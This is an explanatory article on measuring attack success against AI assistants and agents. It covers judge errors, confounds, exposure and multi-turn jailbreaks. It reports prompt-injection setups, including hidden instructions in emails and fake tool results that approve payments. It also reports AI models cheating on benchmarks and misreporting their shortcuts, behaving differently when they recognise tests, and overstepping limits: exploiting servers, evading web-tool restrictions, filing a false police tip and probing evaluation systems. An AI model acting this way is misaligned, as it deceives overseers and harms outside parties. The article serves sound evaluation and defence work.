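Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. In 1,000 attempts, the judge flags 18 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. The reported success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and nearly three quarters of the flagged responses are false positives.

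False alarms matter most when attacks rarely work, because the judge then has many failed attacks to misclassify as successes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true success rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out, which is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). For this judge, that rate is one third. The judge overstates true rates below one third and understates those above it, which makes strong and weak defences look more alike than they are.

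An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for *α*:

$$\alpha = \frac{r-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.067-0.05}{0.9-0.05} = 0.02$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. The correction fails if the judge's true positive rate and false positive rate are equal, because the verdicts then carry no information about which attacks worked.

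Repeated attempts make false alarms much worse. Consider a model that never complies, tested with the same judge and 25 attempts per goal. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a goal is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{25} \approx 0.72$$

Suppose a judge has a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, its errors are independent, and attackers make 25 attempts at each goal. The evaluator would report that attackers reached 72% of the goals, even if they reached none. If the errors are not independent, the figure can be much lower. A judge that always misreads responses to the same 5% of goals, and never errs on the others, would produce a 25-attempt rate of 5%. At 10,000 attempts per goal, even a judge with an FPR of 0.1% and independent errors would produce a false success on practically every goal. Evaluators who report *k*-attempt rates should therefore have a person confirm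 at least one flagged response before counting a goal as reached.

### Equal accuracy, unequal rates

It would be convenient if a judge's errors cancelled out when comparing two models, but this happens only if the judge makes the same errors on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. The following error rates produce this result:

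| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second. Either error lowers accuracy by the same amount, but a missed success lowers the reported attack success rate and a false alarm raises it.

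Such errors can arise from a model's style. Suppose assistant B warns employees about a suspicious email by quoting the hidden instruction, while A silently ignores it. A judge that searches replies for the attacker's address would count B's warnings as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a similar case in which two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful compliance, but seldom did so for other models. They also cite an attack whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a model judge, which reversed the models' order.

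The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Some attacks add strings of meaningless characters, which can make a model ramble. If the judge mistakes the rambling for harmful content, the attack will look more effective than it is.

### The March 2026 audit

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) examined how judges perform on the output of real attacks. Using 100 HarmBench requests and four open models, they compared five attacks: repeatedly sending the plain request, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt, and best-of-N, which randomly alters characters and samples many responses. Of the 6,642 responses labelled, they labelled 2,370 themselves and hired people to label the rest. The labellers scored compliance from 1 to 5, and a 3 or higher counted as harmful even if the instructions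 would not have worked.

Schwinn and colleagues then tested four judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. On plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time, compared with 58% on the larger Gemma model. Changing the score at which a judge flagged a response didn't solve the problem.

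The judge's errors also changed which attack looked best. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed. Best-of-N produces many samples, which gave the judge many chances to wrongly flag a response.

Using several judges did not reliably prevent labelling errors, because a majority vote corrects only the errors that judges make independently. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. When three judges all mislabelled a response, the fourth usually did too.

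In the audit, people labelled only responses that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues limited the labelling because most attacks fail, and paying people to read thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. The near-chance accuracy therefore applies to a set of difficult responses, not to everything the models produced.

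A judge can have high overall accuracy but near-chance accuracy on difficult responses, and those responses can determine the reported success rate. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals that any judge recognises, and the other 100 are difficult to judge and include 20 real successes. A judge that guesses at random on the difficult responses is right about 95% of the time overall. But it would report a success rate of 5% instead of 2%, because it flags 10 of the 20 successes and 40 of the 80 failures as successes.

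The design also leaves out every success that StrongREJECT missed. Correcting only for false alarms can lower a success rate but never raise it. If StrongREJECT missed more successes for one attack than for another, the corrected ranking could also be wrong.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many flagged responses were harmful. It gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total of 6,642, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The paper reports that the number of responses falls as the score rises from 1 to 5, so the harmless ones were probably the majority. In that case, about one in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged was harmful. If the percentages are right, nearly four in five were harmful, and false alarms inflated the success rates much less.

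### Labelling both kinds of verdict

Timm and colleagues had people check a sample of 600 responses, some that their judge had flagged as successful attacks and some that it had not. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Checking only flagged responses could not have revealed any of these misses. The judge missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, so a comparison between those topics would need a separate correction for each.

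The 23.6% may itself be too low for the full evaluation. For 400 of the 600 responses, Timm and colleagues chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged ones. If flagged responses were rarer than that in the full evaluation, the sample contained too few unflagged responses, and therefore too few missed successes. An evaluator can avoid this bias by weighting each group by its actual size:

1. For each combination of model and attack, draw a random sample of flagged responses and another of unflagged ones.
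2. Have people label both samples without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. Two people should label some of the same responses, to show how far they agree.
3. Multiply the share of real successes in each sample by the share of all responses that belong to that group, and add the two results.

Suppose a judge flags 670 of 10,000 responses, or 6.7%. People label 200 flagged responses and find 54 real successes, or 27%, then label 200 unflagged responses and find none. The corrected rate is 0.067 × 27%, or about 1.8%. Sampling error in the 27% puts this rate between roughly 1.4% and 2.2%. But by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the unflagged responses could also be successes, which would add another 1.4 points. The true rate could therefore be between about 1.4% and 3.6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from successes the judge may have missed, so further labelling should focus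 on the unflagged responses.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the interval

If the judge's error rates come from a separate set of labelled responses, the evaluator has to use the inverted formula. Lee and colleagues show how to include the uncertainty in those error rates. With *n* test responses, *m*₀ labelled failures and *m*₁ labelled successes, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

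$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}+\alpha^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

The first term comes from the test, and the other two from estimating the judge's error rates. In the example with a reported rate of 6.7%, suppose the evaluator has 1,000 test responses, 200 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes. The 95% interval would run from 0.2% to 3.8% if the error rates were known exactly, but including their uncertainty widens it to between 0% and 5.9%. Nearly 80% of the variance comes from estimating the FPR, so labelling more failures would help far more than labelling more successes. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. They also adjust the interval slightly to make it more reliable in small samples.

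Evaluators can also estimate the uncertainty in a corrected figure by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing the data at random to see how much the result varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method when correcting a model's verdicts on whether comments in scientific peer reviews were similar. It redrew the papers and the model's error rates 10,000 times, recalculated the corrected figure each time, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For attacks, the evaluator would redraw whole goals or groups of related prompts instead of papers.

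### When a correction makes things worse

The accuracy of a correction depends on how closely the labelled responses match those in the test. The judge used by Maple and colleagues wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses in their labelled set and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. With those error rates, it should have flagged at least 37.9% of the responses in any large test, even if every one was safe. But in the main evaluation it flagged only 18.65% of the responses to attacks. The inverted formula gives a true rate of about −42%, which is impossible. The labelled responses must therefore have been harder to judge than those in the evaluation, or different in some other way.

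Maple and colleagues treat the absolute rates with caution but consider the judge stable enough to compare models. They acknowledge that its errors may differ between models and so might not cancel out in the comparison. Three of the eight models appeared safer under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether those models recognised the attacks, failed to understand them, or gave disguised answers that the judge could not decode.

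Labelling responses from only one model and using the same error rates for every model saves work, but it can make a comparison worse. In the example of the two equally vulnerable systems, applying the average TPR of 0.83 and the average FPR of 0.23 to both turns the reported rates of 46% and 60% into 38% and 62%. The false gap grows from 14 points to about 23 because the formula divides it by the difference between TPR and FPR, which is 0.6. The smaller that difference is, the more the correction enlarges a false gap.

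In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this problem in real data, though on exam questions instead of attacks. On biology questions, the difference between one judge's TPR and FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the weaker one look better, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends estimating the difference separately for each model before relying on any correction. If the difference is close to zero, the evaluator needs a better judge or more human labels.

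The email firm has only 400 runs to check, so it doesn't need a statistical correction. A program can search each assistant's outgoing mail for company data, and employees can read all 400 records without knowing which model produced them.

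## Ruling out other explanations for a difference

Even if every verdict is correct and there are enough emails to rule out chance, something other than the models' resistance could explain the gap between 6% for model A and 10% for model B. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. To attribute the better score to the model, the evaluator has to know what else differed between the two runs.

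### Matching the conditions

An experimenter should change only the model when testing whether model A is safer than model B, and only the defence when testing whether a defence works. The table shows how other differences can distort these comparisons.

| Condition | Comparing A with B | Testing a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | If only A's instructions warn about suspicious emails, A looks safer. | If the defended assistant also gets stricter general instructions, the defence looks better. |
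| Message format | If B gets the email pasted into the employee's own message and A gets it as a tool's output, B probably looks less safe, because developers train models to obey users. | If the defence's software also strips out the formatting that carried the attack, the defence looks better. |
| Tools | If only B can send email, A looks safer. | If the defended assistant has fewer tools, the defence looks better. |
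| Reasoning mode | If only A reasons at length before acting, the gap can move in either direction. Reasoning may help a model notice an attack or help it carry one out. | The same applies if only the defended assistant reasons at length. |
| Filters | If only A runs behind its provider's filters, A looks safer. | If the provider's own filters are on only in the defended runs, the defence looks better. |
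| Attempts | If B faces more attempts per goal, A looks safer. | If the undefended assistant faces more attempts, the defence looks better. |
| Attacker effort | If the attacker developed the attacks against A, A looks less safe. | If the attacker never studied the defence, the defence looks better. |
| Judge | If the judge raises more false alarms on B, A looks safer. | If the defence's warnings set off false alarms, the defence looks worse. |

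Matching conditions can mean using different settings for each model. Developers train open models on conversations in a particular format, and using A's format for B could make B's answers ramble. The evaluator should therefore use each model's documented format. If the firm is choosing between two finished products, it should also leave each provider's filters on, since they are part of what it will buy. The result then supports a claim about the products but not about the models inside them.

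Evaluators can overlook a mismatch in test settings for a long time. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI reports that its staff had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify this setting, so the staff discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the other evaluators had published.

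A defence can also work for a reason its developer didn't intend. Suppose the firm's new filter scans each email for hidden instructions and, to save computing time, shortens long emails. If most of the planted instructions are at the bottom, the shortening may stop the attacks while the scanning does nothing. The evaluator can check this by testing a third version of the assistant that shortens emails without scanning them. This version serves as a control, like a placebo in a drug trial.

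### Timing, carry-over and held-out tasks

In the earlier example of a filter and a drop in attack success from 14% to 8%, the provider's update may have caused the whole drop. If it did, and it came between a week of tests without the filter and a week of tests with it, the firm would wrongly credit the filter.

Interleaving the runs avoids this. The evaluator spreads the emails over the whole fortnight and sends each one to both versions within a few minutes, in random order. Each version then has half its runs before the provider's change and half after it, so both have a rate of about 11%, and the filter correctly appears to have no effect. That 11% is an average across the change, and isn't the rate for either week. Interleaving doesn't remove the change's effect on each version's rate, so the evaluator should also plot the results by date and look for a jump.

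Interleaving is less helpful for comparing A with B if they come from different providers, because a change to B doesn't affect A. The evaluator can run the same small set of emails at the start, middle and end of the test to check whether either model has changed.

A second hazard is carry-over, in which one run affects the next. If the assistant forwards an invoice to an outside address on Monday, that message stays in its "Sent" folder. On Tuesday the assistant may treat the address as a regular contact and comply more readily. An earlier refusal in the same conversation could instead make it more likely to refuse. Carry-over also means the runs are not independent, as the error bars assume. The problem is worst when the two versions share a mailbox, because a successful attack on the undefended assistant then changes the test for the defended one. Every run should therefore start with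 a new conversation, an empty memory and a fresh copy of the mailbox.

Evaluators also need to keep some tasks out of the development of both attacks and defences. CAISI did this for attacks in its hijacking study. It matters for defences because a developer who keeps the best of several versions is partly selecting for luck. Suppose a developer tests ten versions on 100 emails, and each version has a true attack success rate of 10%. If the results vary independently, the best version will score between 5% and 6% on average, so the developer will seem to have nearly halved the risk. On new emails, that version would score about 10%. All the wordings of one idea should go in the same set, or the "new" emails will contain near-copies of the old ones.

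### Resistance or incapacity

Suppose a defence for an agent cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 8%. It also cuts the share of user tasks that the agent completes from 80% to 40%. An agent can obey a planted instruction only if it gets as far as the email or page that contains it, so the attack success rate is a product of two chances:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) = \Pr(\text{exposure}) \times \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{exposure})$$

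If the agent reaches the planted text as often as it completes its tasks, the attack's chance of success once the agent reached the text was 0.20 / 0.80 = 25% before the defence and 0.08 / 0.40 = 20% after it. Halving the exposure would have cut the attack success rate from 20% to 10% even if the agent had stayed as easy to fool. So 10 of the 12 percentage points in the drop come from the agent getting less done, and only 2 come from better resistance.

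Completion is only a rough measure of exposure, though, because an agent can read the planted text and then fail its task for some other reason, including the attack itself. It is better to record whether the text entered the model's input. If the undefended agent had read it in 90% of runs and the defended one in 72%, the attack's success rate given exposure would have fallen from 22% to 11%, and the defence would look much more worthwhile.

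Dividing by exposure can mislead if the defended agent reaches the planted text mainly on easy tasks, because the evaluator is then comparing different sets of tasks. To avoid this, the evaluator can add a test that puts the planted text directly into the input of both versions of the agent, so that exposure is 100%.

A model can also try to follow a hidden instruction and fail. To estimate how often this happens, the evaluator can have an employee openly ask for the same action. Suppose A successfully forwards an invoice in only half of such requests, while B always succeeds. If A fails just as often when following an attacker, it tried to obey about 12% of the hidden instructions, rather than the 6% it completed. B tried to obey 10%, so A would be slightly easier to fool. Debenedetti and colleagues saw signs of this problem in AgentDojo. More capable models tended to be easier to attack,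 partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection had worked.

AgentDojo reports usefulness alongside the attack success rate. Its "benign utility" is the share of user tasks an agent completes when nobody attacks it. Its "utility under attack" is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects. An agent that books a hotel for the user but also sends the attacker money does not count as a success on the second measure.

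The two measures can differ sharply. With a filter that stops all work as soon as it detects an injection, an agent might complete 80% of tasks when there is no attack and 5% under attack, with an attack success rate of zero. The firm's invoices would be safe, but anyone who could email the firm could stop the assistant from working.

The original drop from 20% to 8% is still real. A less active assistant does leak fewer invoices, which may be all the firm cares about. But the drop doesn't show that the assistant has become better at recognising attacks, so the leaks may return once somebody restores its ability to work.

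### Solutions nobody intended

A model can look safer than it is because it lacks capability. In tests of hacking or coding ability, models can look more capable than they are by getting the answer in a way the evaluator didn't intend. A difference between two models may then reflect how readily they take shortcuts.

In late 2025, CAISI searched the logs of its own agent tests for such cases and found two kinds. Some agents obtained information that the task was supposed to withhold, and others satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the task.

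- Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, each of which hides a secret string. The puzzles come from past competitions, and people have posted solutions online. GPT-5 solved puzzles by finding these solutions three times, and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did so once.
- On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software in which someone had already fixed the bug. Another model, o4-mini, passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the scoring but would not have been real fixes. In one of them, it disabled a check that was failing instead of correcting the cause.
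- In CVE-Bench, the agent has to exploit a specific known flaw in a server. On CAISI's version with 15 tasks, five models caused the required effect without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, was supposed to trap a server in an endless loop but simply flooded it with random data until it stopped responding.

In a set of 498 tasks, five tasks change the score by 1 percentage point, but in a set of 15, one task changes it by nearly 7. Failed attempts were far more common than successful ones. In one analysis, all 14 models tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench puzzle, and none ever guessed right.

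These counts can't be used to rank the models by honesty, because CAISI used old logs with different numbers of runs per model and its search may have missed cases. People did confirm every successful case that CAISI reported.

A final score doesn't show whether an agent cheated, because a copied answer and an honest one both count as 1. The transcript, a record of everything the agent wrote and did, can show the difference. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI, which had too many transcripts for people to read, gave each one to three language models, along with the intended solution and a list of known shortcuts. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 that the agent had taken a shortcut, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. The models flagged too many cases at first, so staff read the flagged cases and tightened the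 instructions. Giving the models the intended solution made their reviews much more reliable.

The review also exposed faults in CAISI's own instructions. Its Cybench prompt did not prohibit looking up solutions. Its CVE-Bench prompt banned extra information so broadly that it ruled out downloading the software's source code, which a human researcher would normally do. If one model interprets a vague rule strictly and another interprets it loosely, the difference in their scores partly reflects those interpretations. CAISI rewrote the rules and moved its coding tests offline.

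The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempts to cheat in every model it checked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or leaving its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures because the automated monitor can miss attempts, and they include failed attempts.

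Asking the models could not replace reading the transcripts. When asked, the models did not consistently report the shortcut they had taken, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often omitted it too.

One way to measure cheating is to set a task that can't be solved honestly, so that every success is a cheat. According to NIST, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built such versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability in its hacking tests, and thinks that training methods matter a great deal. An evaluator therefore can't tell without checking whether cheating has inflated a stronger model's lead, or by how much.

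### Models that recognise a test

Some shortcuts begin when a model works out that it is being tested. Anthropic, in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), reports cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and decrypted the benchmark's answers. Safety tests have a different problem. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in use. If the new model recognises more tests than the old one, it may look safer even if it is not.

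Companies now report on evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it treated a situation as a test. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or higher meant that these signs were connected to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

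The 43% is an estimate of how often recognising the test influenced a choice, but not of whether the choice became safer or by how much. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of either. Without one, a reader can't tell how much of any improvement over Mythos 5.1 would remain if neither model recognised the test.

Measuring how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour requires an experiment. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an earlier Anthropic system card that describes one. Researchers suppressed a pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. The model then mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect, so it is unlikely that disturbing the model's activity was enough by itself to cause the rise. The resulting rate was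 higher than the ordinary rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and lower than that of Sonnet 4.5, but those models were still aware of tests, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses a similar result from the Sonnet 4.5 system card. One of the suppressed patterns represented "fake or suspicious content". Resisting a malicious request requires some suspicion, so suppressing that pattern could make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to recognizing tests.

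*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a simpler experiment, which added one line to the prompt of a task that tempts models to cheat. The line stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With it, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated less with or without the line, but the line increased its lead from 23 percentage points to 46. An evaluator whose test resembled the version with the line would therefore have measured twice the improvement between the two models. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

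Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared tests with real use at OpenAI, looking at how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models handled these less well in tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose worsened them. A model that wrongly guesses that a test is about persistence, for instance, may push through a warning it would otherwise have heeded. This result may be compatible with peralice's, because peralice's extra line mentioned behaviour as well as testing.

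Other evidence is mixed too. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, studied 37 open models and found that 24 could distinguish tests from other prompts better than chance. When they changed the framing of HarmBench requests, 21 of 140 comparisons showed a significant change, and compliance rose by up to 30 percentage points. At the usual 5% level, about 7 comparisons would be significant by chance. Framing a request as hypothetical is also a familiar jailbreak technique, so it may change a model's answer even if the model cannot distinguish tests from other prompts.

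*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which open models that wrote about being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also describes models that never mentioned a test but scored as safer after training on documents about how evaluations work. Searching transcripts for phrases such as "this is a test" would miss that effect.

Most of this research concerns misconduct by the model itself, so it doesn't show how much recognizing a test changes the success rate of injected emails. The firm can measure that directly by sending each email in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as an attacker at "example.com", and one with realistic names and addresses. If A's success rate changes much more than B's between versions, the firm should distrust the comparison. A small change would be reassuring only about the signs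 the evaluator varied. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even a tool that reads a model's internal activity needs data from real use to confirm that it works, and real use is what the evaluator was trying to predict.

### Isolation against realism

In an isolated test environment, web pages stay the same from run to run, agents can't look up the answers, and the agents' mistakes harm nobody. Connecting the agents to the real internet makes the test more realistic but loses all three advantages.

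*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to evade a web tool's limits, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

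Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model used a Philadelphia police form to submit an invented sighting, which the police system marked as spam. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

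Suspending tests on the live web protects outsiders, but it can also make models harder to compare. If Anthropic tested an older model on the live web and tests its successor on copies of web pages, a fall in unwanted actions could come from the new environment rather than the new model. To tell which, Anthropic would have to run the older model on the copies too.

Isolation could also make tests easier for models to recognise, although realism doesn't guarantee that a model will take the consequences seriously. After Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises, Anthropic edited one transcript to add stronger signs that the setting was real. Given the edited version, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but attacked anyway.

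An evaluator also cannot assume that a test environment is isolated because it was configured to be. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it found various configuration errors in its test environments that models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems. At AISI, a faulty setup had made one hacking test impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside service, and the attempt set off a security alert. An evaluator should therefore log network traffic in every run rather than rely on the settings.

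Evaluators can choose something between a sealed environment and the open internet. CAISI lets agents in its hacking tests install software packages and visit a short list of approved sites. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes replaying recorded conversations from real use, with names removed, and having the new model write the next reply. This preserves much of the realism without touching live systems. It works less well for agents, because a recorded mailbox contains no replies to messages that the original assistant never sent.

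The email firm can get most of what it needs from a copy of a real mailbox, made with employees' consent and with sensitive details replaced. The test mail server can accept every outgoing message, report it as delivered and store it for the evaluator. A and B then receive the same realistic emails, and the invoice doesn't reach anyone outside the test if an attack succeeds.

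## Testing conversations and tool-using agents

The firm's evaluator sends each email once, lets the assistant read it and checks what happens. Many jailbreak tests are simpler, with one prompt, one response and one verdict. Both methods leave out much of what attackers can do. A user whose request is refused can read the refusal and try something else, and the model's compliance with earlier requests may affect its next answer. Attackers can plant instructions in an agent's tool results as well as in emails, and some agents keep notes between sessions, so a planted instruction could take effect days later. An agent can also do harm through its actions without writing anything objectionable.

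### From responses to conversations

In a test of conversations, the evaluator usually wants to know whether the attacker succeeded at any point within *T* turns, where a turn is one message and the reply to it. Let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the chance that the attack succeeds at turn *t* if it failed at every earlier turn. Then

$$\Pr(\text{success within } T \text{ turns}) = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

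If every *h<sub>t</sub>* is the same, this is the earlier formula for independent attempts. If the chances over five turns are instead 0%, 0%, 5%, 15% and 30%, the attack succeeds in 43% of conversations. An evaluator who sends only the opening message will record no successes, however often they repeat it.

Several attempts within one conversation can also be less likely to produce a success than the same number of independent attempts. Suppose that in one conversation out of five the model becomes cooperative, and each reply has a 40% chance of giving the attacker what they want. In the others the chance is 2.5%, so the average is 10%. Five independent attempts at 10% would succeed at least once 41% of the time, but five turns in the same conversation do so only 28% of the time, because the successes are concentrated in a few conversations. The evaluator therefore has to count the conversations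 in which the attack succeeded rather than calculate that number from the success rate per reply. Error bars should also be based on the number of conversations, since 50 conversations of 20 turns each provide at most 50 independent tests, not 1,000.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured how replies change as a conversation continues, using three open models and two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a classifier labelled every reply. Depending on the model and request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The range fell to 38% to 61% at the sixth reply and 15% to 44% at the 51st. These are shares of replies, including replies after the model had already complied, so they don't show in how many conversations the model complied.

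As the long conversations went on, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, so the user's messages becoming more openly harmful can't explain the whole decline. Salmani and Lewis suspect that the accumulated history matters, but they can't separate its effect from that of repetition or length. They tested only two requests, which is enough to show that such a decline can happen but not how common it is.

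The scoring rule can matter as much as the number of turns. In *SEMA-Auto* (2026), the GOAT attack succeeded on 5.0% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B by the paper's main measure, but on 66.7% when success at any of up to ten turns counted. The paper notes that this second measure favours attacks that run longer. It should never give a lower success rate than the first, yet another attack's rate against GPT-4.1-mini fell from 61.6% to 28.9%, so the two measures must also differ in some other way.

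### More turns or more tries

A ten-turn conversation gives an attacker ten chances to get a harmful reply. If it succeeds more often than a single prompt, the extra chances may be the only reason.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked four defences built on Llama 3 8B. Up to three people worked on each of 240 HarmBench requests, for at most 30 minutes each. On the three defences that allowed a direct comparison, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-turn attacks combined. About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one turn.

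The result showed that low success rates for automated attacks were poor evidence of safety against human attackers. The study could not isolate the effect of multiple turns, because it also replaced programs with people and did not limit how many messages they could send in the time allowed. Li and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as one-to-one, and suggest restricting people to a single turn in future work.

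*AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attacker succeeded 86% of the time in five turns, compared with 35% in one. The paper attributes the increase to the attacker's ability to adapt and the gradual weakening of the model's defences. But if every request were equally difficult, at least one of five independent single-turn tries would succeed 1 − 0.65<sup>5</sup>, or 88%, of the time. Real requests vary in difficulty, so retries would probably succeed less often than that. Without a test of five separate single-turn tries, it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the conversation and how much from the extra tries.

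*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) has a similar problem, because it compared a whole conversation with a single query. It found much more harm on three models when a simulated user spread an aim over several turns than when one query stated the whole aim. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave single-turn and multi-turn attacks one attempt each at the same goals, and the multi-turn attacks did better. However, its single-turn prompts came from a separate prompt-writing tool, so their quality could account for some of the gap.

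Removing the earlier conversation while keeping the attack otherwise the same gives better evidence. In *Automating Deception* (2025), attacks seeking help with illegal activities succeeded against GPT-4o Mini 0.70% of the time without the earlier conversation and 33.50% of the time with it. Extra tries are unlikely to explain such a large difference. But attacks almost never succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash even with the earlier conversation, and for some GPT models, including it made attacks seeking offensive content less successful.

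Other comparisons found little benefit from using several turns. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one program to attack a tool-using agent with a single message and another to use up to three turns. In training, the single-message program reached a peak success rate of 73.1%, and the multi-turn program reached 77.4%. *M2S* (2025) converted jailbreak conversations written by people into single prompts, which worked as well as the originals or better on many models. The people who wrote those conversations may still have needed several turns to find attacks that worked.

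*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison on recent models. Uchibeke, who works for a company that develops payment controls for agents, replayed 4,371 attacks that people had written against a payment agent in a public contest. Each of 14 models received either the attacker's last message alone or all of the attacker's messages in order. In the settings where the agent could pay some recipients but not others, money went to a forbidden recipient in 10 of 39,324 runs with the last message alone and 130 of 37,518 runs with the full sequence.

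Nearly all of this gap came from one trick, a fake tool result in the attacker's messages that approved the recipient. Without the 103 attempts that used it, the counts are 9 and 19. The successes were also far from independent, since a single contest session produced 67 of the 140. The replay may have weakened both versions of the attacks, because people wrote their later messages in response to the contest's own agent, not the 14 models, and a last message may make little sense by itself.

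This evidence could mean that a conversation is mainly a convenient way to get more tries, or that the earlier turns themselves make a model easier to persuade. The 2025 result for GPT-4o Mini is hard to explain unless earlier turns have some effect. The other comparisons suggest that this effect depends heavily on the model and the attack, and that headline gaps such as 86% versus 35% can exaggerate it.

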